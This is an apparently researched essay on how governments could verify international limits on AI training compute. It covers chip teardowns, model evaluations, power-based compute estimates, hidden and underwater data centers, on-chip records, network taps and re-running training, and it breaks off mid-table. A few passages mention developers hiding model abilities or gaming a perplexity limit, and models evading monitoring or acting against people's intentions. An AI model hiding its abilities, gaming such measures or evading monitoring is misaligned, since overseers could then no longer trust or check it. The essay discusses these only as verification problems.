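Technical intelligence (TECHINT) involves obtaining foreign technology and examining it, as specialists did with Belenko's MiG-25. A government that can't get inside a foreign data center may still be able to buy one of its chips or download one of its models. Measurement and signature intelligence (MASINT), which the five-part list omits, doesn't require obtaining the technology. Its most useful measurement for AI is electric power, because power limits how much computing a site can do.

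### Taking a chip apart

A teardown laboratory opens a chip's package, photographs the silicon under a microscope and compares it with known designs. Markings, layout and wire spacing can show which factory made each part. The Canadian research firm TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained an Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's leading AI chips, and finished its first analyses. The firm later examined several samples. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC made the processors and that Samsung and SK Hynix made the high-bandwidth memory, which was an older type.

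This helps analysts count chips, because it confirms that Huawei's output is limited by its stock of foreign parts. If later samples contained only Chinese parts, they would know that this limit no longer applied.

But a teardown only identifies the parts in the chips it examines. If a laboratory picked ten Ascend chips at random and found foreign processors in all of them, up to a quarter of Huawei's output could still lack them, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Real samples aren't random, since laboratories examine whatever chips they can obtain.

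Teardowns also show how advanced a factory is. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) describes a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis of a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The chip's closest wires were 32.5 nanometers apart, tighter than in Intel's most advanced process, but it had 38 percent fewer transistors per unit of area. An AI chip from the same production line would face similar limits. The teardown can't show how many working chips the factory produces, which matters more for verification.

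A captured processor also doesn't show what it has computed. Its working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a chip that helped train a forbidden model looks the same as one that served customers. A server's storage drives might still hold logs, but a government would have to obtain the server first.

### Testing a released model

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A foreign government can then examine the models directly, much as it would a captured aircraft. In the United States, this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 and has since tested newer ones.

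In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including programming, mathematics and hacking. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind the best American models. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks.

| Test | Are the problems public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
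|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 78% | 44% |

The gaps may be larger on the unpublished tests because developers can train a model on public problems, deliberately or by accident. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also did badly on the public hacking puzzles (a score that CAISI estimated from a subset of them). Some of the public tests may also have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. To keep the comparison fair, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly.

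Possession makes such tests more reliable. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model, made by another Chinese company, Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the answers. Testers had less freedom with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because they examined it before its weights were due for release. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the hosting arrangement restricted the choice of tests. The estimate of the model's overall hacking ability therefore came from a single set of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

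Other governments can check findings about a downloaded model by repeating the tests, which they can't do with an agent's report. The evidence therefore depends less on one agency. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American center, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By early December, NIST was listing newer items from the center, including one on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

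### Why a good model doesn't prove a large run

These tests measure what a model can do, while most of the proposed agreements limit the computation used to train it. A model's ability is related to its training computation, but not closely enough to infer one from the other. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits its better performance to improved training after the initial run. A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computation than reaching the same ability independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models in this way. The committee was arguing for tougher policies toward China, but if it is even partly right, a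 capable Chinese model is weak evidence of a large training run.

An analyst who has a model's weights can count its parameters and see how many it uses for each token, but calculating the training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which is in the developer's records and not in the weights. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time would take 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 50 trillion. The first run would comply with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and the second would break it, but the two weight files would be the same size.

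TECHINT is also limited to past runs whose products a government has managed to obtain. CAISI took only 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish assessing it, but the training was over before the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it worked on security. A developer that had broken an agreement could keep its weights permanently, and a government may never obtain anything from a secret run.

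Teardowns help more indirectly, by showing how fast a chip is and how much power it uses. An analyst needs both figures to convert a site's electricity use into an amount of computing.

### From megawatts to a training run

The U.S. Defense Department recognized MASINT as a discipline in 1986, although militaries had been locating artillery by its sound since the First World War. For a data center, the calculation starts with power. By the rule of thumb from Koopmanschap and Barten, 10 MW supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The rest is arithmetic:

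10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% utilization = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The 40 percent figure is an assumption, and an analyst outside the building can't measure the true value. It might be 30 percent for a poorly organized run and 50 percent for an unusually efficient one.

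The power needed per chip is also uncertain. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW alone, but about 150 MW with the rest of their servers and the network. That is 1.5 kW per chip, which is close to the figure in CoreWeave's share prospectus and 50% more than the rule of thumb. Higher power per chip lengthens the time a 10 MW site would need to reach 10^25 FLOP, while newer, more efficient chips shorten it. The table shows how the time changes with these assumptions.

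| Assumption | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Utilization | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 10,000 | 40% | 29 days |
| Efficient run | 10,000 | 50% | 23 days |
| 1.5 kilowatts per chip | 6,700 | 40% | 43 days |
| 1.5 kilowatts per chip, inefficient run | 6,700 | 30% | 58 days |
| Chips projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028 | 50,000 | 40% | 6 days |

The power measurement could also be wrong. If it were off by up to a factor of 1.4 either way, the range Epoch AI expects for most of its estimates, the estimated training time on H100s would range from 17 to 81 days. An analyst who didn't know which chips the site had would get a range of 3 to 81 days. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could shorten the fastest times further.

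Even with such a wide range, an analyst can set a ceiling by choosing the assumptions that allow the most computing. If a site draws 1 MW and has the efficient chips projected for Omaha, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year of nonstop use at full 16-bit speed. The analyst could therefore establish, without entering the building, that the site had not broken a limit of 10^27 FLOP by itself that year. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the analyst could clear almost no sites this way, since 1 MW of ordinary H100s could reach that limit in 29 days.

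A record of electricity use over time gives a tighter ceiling on how much computation a site could have done than a single reading does. By the rule-of-thumb figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 7 gigawatt-hours. A site with H100s that used only half that much electricity during the period in question could hardly have done the whole run.

However, a high reading doesn't show that a training run took place. A site that used 7 gigawatt-hours in a month may have trained one model with 10^25 FLOP, trained a hundred with 10^23 each, or spent the month answering customers' questions. The ceiling also applies to only one site, so it can't rule out a run split across several sites. An analyst needs information from inside the site to learn how it used its power.

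### Smelters, bitcoin mines and hospitals

Power data could also help to find unknown sites. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night, but a data center's demand is high and nearly flat, so it should stand out in a utility's records. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of power monitoring.

But many other customers also have flat demand, as the table shows. The data center counts are estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten take from earlier research, which probably missed some sites in China.

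| Continuous demand | Data centers worldwide | Other customers with similar demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 at or above this size | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses |
| 1 MW | Somewhere between the figures above and below | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 at or above this size | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

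An analyst can easily rule out some of these. An aluminum smelter doesn't look like a data center from above, and public directories list hospitals. Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish from data centers because they are also buildings full of chips and fans. The specialized machines in a bitcoin mine can't train an AI model, but they turn electricity into heat as steadily as AI chips do. U.S. officials had identified 137 cryptocurrency mines by 2024, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each.

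Access to utility records is a bigger limitation. The utility holds them, and a government that was breaking an agreement would have little reason to share them. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them. Without the records, a foreign analyst has to estimate power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, so the estimate is not independent of the imagery analysis.

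Sensors on the ground could provide independent evidence. Cooling compressors and fans make noise and ground vibrations, and computers emit radio waves. Only one of the eight proposals, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, includes instruments to record these signals. The instruments have to be near the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search a country. They see the most promise in vibration sensors for underground sites, which satellites can't image, but don't say how large a site must be for the sensors to work. Placing sensors secretly would be espionage on foreign soil, with all its risks, whereas an agreement could provide for sensors the host state accepts.

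### A data center on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* is the most detailed public study of these methods. It examines whether a state could train a leading model in underwater data centers without anyone noticing. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel capsule off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander now operates underwater data centers commercially. The study considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW, over 600 times as much power as Microsoft's capsule.

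Nearly all of that power would end up as heat in the sea. The study estimates the warming by dividing the heat by the amount of water that carries it away:

temperature rise = power ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

In almost still water, a 150 MW cluster 300 meters wide would warm the full 35-meter depth by about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top ten meters mix, it would warm that layer by about 2.4°C. A satellite might detect either change. But most open coastal water moves much faster, so the warming there would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C.

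Better satellites don't solve this. Landsat 8 records heat in pixels 100 meters wide and can't measure it through cloud. SatVu's newer thermal satellite is much sharper but lacks the pair of infrared channels scientists use to correct for water vapor when measuring sea temperature. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometers, but that station had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released the water at a single point on the surface.

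Sound carries further, and the transformers that supply the chips would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. A floating microphone might pick up this hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away, depending on the seabed and the weather. The U.S. Navy's Cold War listening network could detect faint sounds across hundreds of kilometers, but it relied on a deep layer of ocean that channels sound, and underwater data centers so far sit in shallow water. A foreign government would therefore usually need to place its sensors inside the host state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast.

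The hum could also be mistaken for other sources, as steady power demand can be on land. Ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms all produce sound in the same narrow band. The study estimates the whole cluster's noise at 127 to 147 decibels, give or take 15, compared with about 156 for one offshore wind turbine. To confirm the source of the noise, an underwater drone would probably have to map the site with sonar. A drone could survey the cluster's 1.7 to 9 hectares in a modest number of passes, but the host could detect the drone. The study concludes that an agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly.

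Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but their microwaves hardly penetrate seawater, so they would receive almost no echo from a data center 30 meters down. Ordinary cameras couldn't photograph it either.

Radar is much better at following the ships that install a submarine cable. About 60 vessels can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a cluster of this size would need. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, and radar images can reveal a vessel that has stopped doing so. The pressure-resistant hulls would probably come from a few large shipyards, which satellites already watch. Tracking the ships does not help if the cable was laid before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

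Maintenance would give observers further chances. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can deal with some of these, but others require a technician to clean or reconnect an optical cable by hand. Microsoft's capsule had only an eighth as many server failures as a comparable installation on land, which the company attributed partly to the capsule's dry nitrogen atmosphere. But nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in optical connections, and the capsule contained no AI chips.

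An operator could install spare equipment in advance, at considerable cost, or bring capsules to the surface for repair, which would require repeated trips by ship. According to the study, satellites would therefore have a better chance of detecting construction and repairs than the computing itself. The study describes hidden sites on land as a more likely problem, partly because technicians there can reach a faulty cable on foot.

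## What runs inside a known data center

The disciplines answer the four questions of verification unevenly, as the table shows. The table splits signals intelligence in two, because intercepted traffic and stolen files are very different evidence, and adds MASINT to the original five disciplines.

| Discipline | Where are the chips? | How many, and what type? | What are they running? | Who runs them, and why? |
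|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMINT | Yes, if someone talks | Often | Yes, but hard to confirm | Yes |
| SIGINT: interception | Sometimes, from suppliers' messages | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| SIGINT: intrusion | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, from code and logs | Often |
| OSINT | Usually, for announced sites | Company totals, some chip types | Hints | Usually the owner |
| IMINT | Sites above about 10 MW | Power, but not chip type | No | No |
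| TECHINT | No | Speed and origin of a chip type | No, though it can test a released model | The maker of the chip or model |
| MASINT | Large heat sources, or sites near a sensor | An upper limit, from power | Only that the machines are on | No |

Only a human source or an intruder can reveal much about the workload. But an engineer may never come forward, and attempts to break in may fail. Without either, a government has only a few hints and an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done.

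### Why training looks like other computing

An AI company uses its chips to train models, serve users and run research experiments, and much of the arithmetic is the same. To answer a question, the chips pass text forward through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about four more operations, so the rule of thumb for training is six operations per parameter for each token.

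Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, makes training even harder to distinguish from everyday use of a model. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training process makes the better attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users, and it can take up much of the run.

Companies know how they divide up their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how the company allocated its computing power and described a plan to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This is more than most outsiders can learn about any AI developer, but the disclosure is voluntary, and a government that was breaking an agreement could publish false figures.

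### Limits on what a model can do

Most of the proposed agreements limit computation, which at least leaves a trace in electricity use. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

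The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

No sensor outside a building can measure a model's perplexity, since better data or a better algorithm can lower it without using any more chips or electricity. An inspector has to run the model on a set of test texts, which requires the weights or supervised access to them. Agencies such as CAISI already test models that developers have released, but a limit on perplexity would have to apply before release.

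According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show why compliance would need checking. A developer could train an extremely capable model to give every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on ordinary text would then be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training algorithms and data. They might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. The three forecasters still support the proposal because they expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard.

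Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. In another of Kaplan's examples, reported by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

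Kaplan also argued that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, and that a limit on the first stage of training would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

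These objections are persuasive, but measuring any of those things would make verification harder, since an inspector would need still more access to the developer's models and staff. A compute limit can cover reinforcement learning more simply. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the treaty draft with the 10^24 FLOP limit also sets a strict limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model. But 1,000 H100s could reach that in three days, and inspectors would have to distinguish this training from serving users.

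### Accounting for the chips' time

With the owner's consent, inspectors can put instruments inside the building. In most proposals, the operator first declares what each group of chips did and when. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is accurate and complete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. Once inspectors have confirmed enough of the declared work, the chips have too little time left for a violation.

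How much of the chips' time inspectors have to account for depends on the limit. In a year, 10,000 H100s provide 87.6 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 0.8 percent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent to rule out a run of that size. For 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for 92 percent. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, they would not have to account for any, because the site could not reach the limit in a year. These figures assume that no other site contributed to the run.

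### Records made by the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how some chips could keep the records themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software logs which code and data the chip uses and signs the log with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. Inspectors could then trace a finished model back through its training.

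They could also test the model without seeing it, using a related feature called Confidential Computing. Both sides supply encrypted data to a program they have approved in advance, and the hardware releases only the result, such as pass or fail.

Versions of these features are already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organization OpenMined. But they may not withstand an attack by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip, and Intel has reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

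### Network taps

A separate device could watch the chips instead. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a design in unusual detail:

1. A simple tap on the fiber-optic link between a group of servers and the outside computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each batch of traffic without interpreting the contents.
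2. The hashes leave through a glass splitter that sends identical copies to the operator and the inspectors. The operator recomputes them to check that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what it contains.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer room inside the facility.
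5. Each side has its own computer in that room. Both check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation that supposedly produced it and test whether the work was allowed.
6. A short verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

An operator who can't produce the matching data fails the test. If the computation gives a different result, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, and the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate.

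The design records more than a FLOP count because, Cankaya argues, knowing total training compute or the split between training and serving users is not enough to enforce rules such as a list of approved models. The evidence should therefore identify each piece of work uniquely.

The tap sits on the outside link because the links between chips carry far more data and would be expensive to monitor. It could miss a training run within one group of servers, which might send very little data over the outside link. The design therefore needs a record of how the chips' time is used, and Cankaya suggests random checks of their memory as an option.

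Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of what the hardware it monitors costs, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. Ordinary commercial parts could in principle be enough. But nobody has shown that the complete system would withstand a hostile government, and Cankaya describes the analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped.

### Power sensors and workload classification

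Inspectors could also put meters on the servers and compare the readings with the declaration. Baker and colleagues propose looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the work needs, and unexpected patterns in the readings.

A slow training run could conceal another one. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent 30 days on a run at 30 percent of peak speed. If the chips could reach 50 percent, the declared run would take only 18 days. In the other 12 days, they could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the strictest proposed limit. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficient the declared run could have been, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

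Workload classification means identifying the type of work from measurements alone. A program would learn from recordings of known workloads and label new ones. In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, while the work of serving users rises and falls with demand during the day. But an operator could add meaningless work to hide either pattern. Scher and Thiergart think classification from power readings would probably be difficult against a determined government, although temporary access to the code could help by providing correctly labeled examples.

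They see more promise in restricting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of 128 could communicate freely with each other, but their link to the outside would be fast enough only for text, not for the updates that chips exchange during training. If each chip produced 5,000 four-byte tokens a second, the group would need about 20 megabits per second. At that speed, an uncompressed update to a model with 100 billion parameters would take 22 hours to send.

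Compression makes a bandwidth limit much less effective. With the 146-fold compression that Covenant-72B's developers achieved, the same update would take nine minutes, which is fast enough for low-communication training. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10^24 FLOP on its own in about seven and a half months. A bandwidth limit would be more useful under a higher compute limit, where a violator would need many groups of chips.

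### Running part of the work again

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. The operator saves snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors start from one snapshot, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get the next snapshot.

The number of segments they have to repeat hardly depends on the size of the run. As with samples of registered chips, about 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing a record in which 1 percent of the segments were false.

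The computation and storage needed for these checks depend on how many segments the operator divides the run into. If a run of 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 segments, 300 checks would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s. With 100,000 segments, the checks would take less than a day, but saving just the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model at every segment would take 20 petabytes, ten times as much as with 10,000 segments.

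Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same answer, because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Inspectors would therefore have to accept small differences, which a forger might exploit. Cankaya describes software called Verde that gets identical results from several Nvidia chips by controlling the order of operations. An operator might also invent snapshots that pass the test without doing the training, and researchers are still developing ways to detect this.

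The inspectors also need a data center that both sides trust, because the operator won't send its model to a foreign computer and the inspectors won't trust results from the operator's. Scher and Thiergart call such a data center "a tall order". Re-running also checks only the work that the operator declared, so inspectors would still need an account of the remaining chip-hours to rule out a secret run.

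### Inspection and what is ready now

Human inspectors could start much sooner. They could count chips, install cameras and check that nobody had moved or replaced the equipment. But Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose turning the chips off as a fallback. Inspectors can verify that a site is using no power much more easily than they can classify its work, so control of known sites looks achievable even if the other instruments fail. But a country could lose the use of data centers worth billions of dollars. Governments might accept that loss for a few suspect sites but refuse it for a whole industry.

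The table gives the state of each method in 2026.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip records | Which code and data produced a model | Basic features on sale, small pilots | Security against a government |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches declared work | Detailed designs, many parts available | No proven complete system |
| Power sensors | Whether chips did more than declared | Meters available, analysis still research | Operators can disguise the work |
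| Bandwidth limits | Whether groups of chips could train together | Small changes to existing technology | Compression |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared run took place | Research methods | A computer center both sides trust |
| Inspection | Number of chips, and whether they are off | Available now | Past computation leaves nothing to see |

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include on-chip methods and three include re-running declared work. Most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

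Access also has to include the relevant evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators see confidential material about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgment. A government would probably guard its secrets from a rival even more closely, a good reason to prefer instruments that release only a short, agreed result.

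### Intelligence or safeguards

Some of these methods look like intelligence collection. A power meter in a server room takes the kind of measurement that MASINT specialists take, and a network tap copies signals, as SIGINT collectors do. If a discipline is defined only by the source of its information, inspectors using these methods would be doing MASINT and SIGINT with permission.

A spy has to hide a sensor, which limits where it can go, and the target may feed it false data. Inspectors who have permission can examine a network tap together with their hosts, and both sides receive the same output. Inspectors also start with the operator's declaration, so they can look for specific errors in it.

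Under nuclear safeguards, countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Wasil and colleagues note that the agency also uses satellite images to check states' declarations and plan inspections. Compute accounting applies the same idea to chips and the hours they run.

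Inspectors can return a year later and weigh the same plutonium, but they can't recover a finished computation that nobody recorded. Safeguards for AI would therefore depend much more than nuclear safeguards do on continuous records, which contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

Checking nuclear warheads is a closer comparison in that respect, because the owner has to prove that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design avoids the problem by letting each side use its own computer and compare results. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

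Safeguards are the better model for a known data center whose owner has agreed to monitoring, but they are much weaker against hidden sites. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret program to enrich uranium while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. A government would still need intelligence to search for undeclared chips.

### Other ways to sort the methods

Researchers who study AI verification generally don't organize it by intelligence discipline. The table shows four alternatives.

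| Scheme | Sorted by | Main groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Access required | National technical means; methods that need access; methods that need special hardware |
| Baker and colleagues | Layer of verification | On-chip features; network taps; analog sensors; whistleblowers; interviews; national intelligence |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Problem to solve | Escape from control; uncontrolled acquisition of chips; hidden capacity |
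| Scher and Thiergart | Policy goal, with intelligence operations listed by sensor | Locating chips; ruling out large training runs; confirming model tests |

Wasil and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for a government that expects another state to refuse cooperation, because it separates the five methods a state can use alone from the five that need access or special chips. Sorting methods by intelligence discipline obscures this distinction, because HUMINT includes both an engineer who is a secret agent and one who answers questions under a treaty.

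The category of methods that a state can use alone is very broad. It includes energy monitoring, which Wasil and colleagues suggest doing either by stealing data from the electricity grid or by placing devices to measure power use. Evidence from these two approaches could be wrong for quite different reasons. The grid operator could have falsified its records, while a device could pick up power meant for a neighboring smelter. Sorting methods by the source of their evidence separates the two, because one relies on stolen records and the other on direct measurement.

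Baker and colleagues write that a verifier has to confirm that the declared work was reported accurately and met the rules, that known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden clusters. Each of their six layers has a method for each of these tasks, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

This makes gaps easy to find. A careful violator will cheat where detection is least likely, so a verifier with a 95 percent chance of catching false declarations and a 30 percent chance of finding hidden clusters has roughly a 30 percent chance of catching that violator. A list of disciplines doesn't show these gaps, and a government could fund every discipline on it and still have no way to check the workload.

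Baker and colleagues describe their verification layers as largely independent, but sorting them by intelligence source casts some doubt on that. Whistleblowing and interviews are both HUMINT, as is part of national intelligence, so a state that restricted a secret run to a few loyal people would weaken all three layers at once. The national intelligence layer also combines agents, intercepts and cyber intrusion, which differ greatly in what they can show about a workload.

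Of their three problems, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable as the compute limit falls, so an agreement would fail there first. They expect controls on known sites and new chips to keep working. Almost all the intelligence methods they compare are for finding hidden sites, so intelligence agencies would be responsible for the part of verification that gets harder as chips improve.

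HUMINT is broader than their grouping suggests. They list whistleblowers only as a way to find hidden capacity, but an insider can also report that a declared data center is running a forbidden job or that a factory is selling chips without recording the sales. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, where human sources could also be important.

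Scher and Thiergart come closest to the traditional disciplines. Listing intelligence operations by sensor shows what a government would have to build and where. MASINT, by contrast, groups a thermal satellite with a vibration sensor buried near a building, even though only the satellite can work without access to the country. The disciplines are more useful for staffing, because they group work that needs similar training, and for judging evidence from people, who can lie.

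### Are images and open sources only supplements?

Baker and colleagues leave satellite images and open sources out of their six layers and call them "less robust" supplements. Their definition of a layer supports this decision, because a layer has to cover every part of the verification problem, and neither satellite images nor open sources can show whether a workload was declared accurately. They also focus on governments determined to hide violations, and such a government could keep a secret site from appearing in either source.

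The reason is less convincing for the search for hidden sites. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a satellite has a good chance of seeing a large enough site under construction, without anyone's permission. Whistleblowers and agents are less reliable, yet they count as full layers because they could, in principle, report on anything. A verifier may benefit more from reliable evidence on one question than from a source that might provide evidence on all of them.

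Baker and colleagues' own proposals also partly depend on these supplements. For example, they propose chips that block forbidden work, but older chips without that feature would remain in use. They suggest inspectors would probably need satellite images, along with human sources and other less technical methods, to find the older clusters and the factories.

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, their ranking is right even for hidden sites, because a violator could use a site too small to identify by satellite or through a permit search.

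## When separate sources corroborate one another

Every intelligence discipline misses a good deal by itself, and analysts have an old rule never to trust a source alone, so a government looking for an undeclared data center would combine several disciplines. In all-source analysis, analysts might compare a satellite image, a power record and an informant's report to see whether all three pointed to the same building.

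The rule rests on three premises. The first is that sources err independently, so two of them are unlikely to be wrong about the same building in the same way. The second is that each source can help answer the same question. The third is that a government trying to deceive foreign analysts can't mislead all their sources at once. If these premises hold, agreement between sources is much stronger evidence than any single source. For AI compute, each premise is only partly true.

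### How much agreement is worth

Analysts can express the strength of a piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 80 percent of hidden data centers have a certain kind of rooftop cooling, and so do 10 percent of the other buildings under suspicion. Seeing that cooling has a likelihood ratio of 8. With several sources, the ratios multiply:

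odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

The multiplication is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. Among buildings that aren't data centers, a misleading picture must not make a misleading power record more likely, and the same must hold for errors about real data centers. The sources may still agree because the claim is true.

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, analysts think there is a 5 percent chance (odds of 1 to 19) that a particular building is an undeclared AI data center. The images have a likelihood ratio of 8, the power records 4 and a human report 15.

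| How the sources are related | Ratios that count | Probability of a hidden data center |
|---|---|---|
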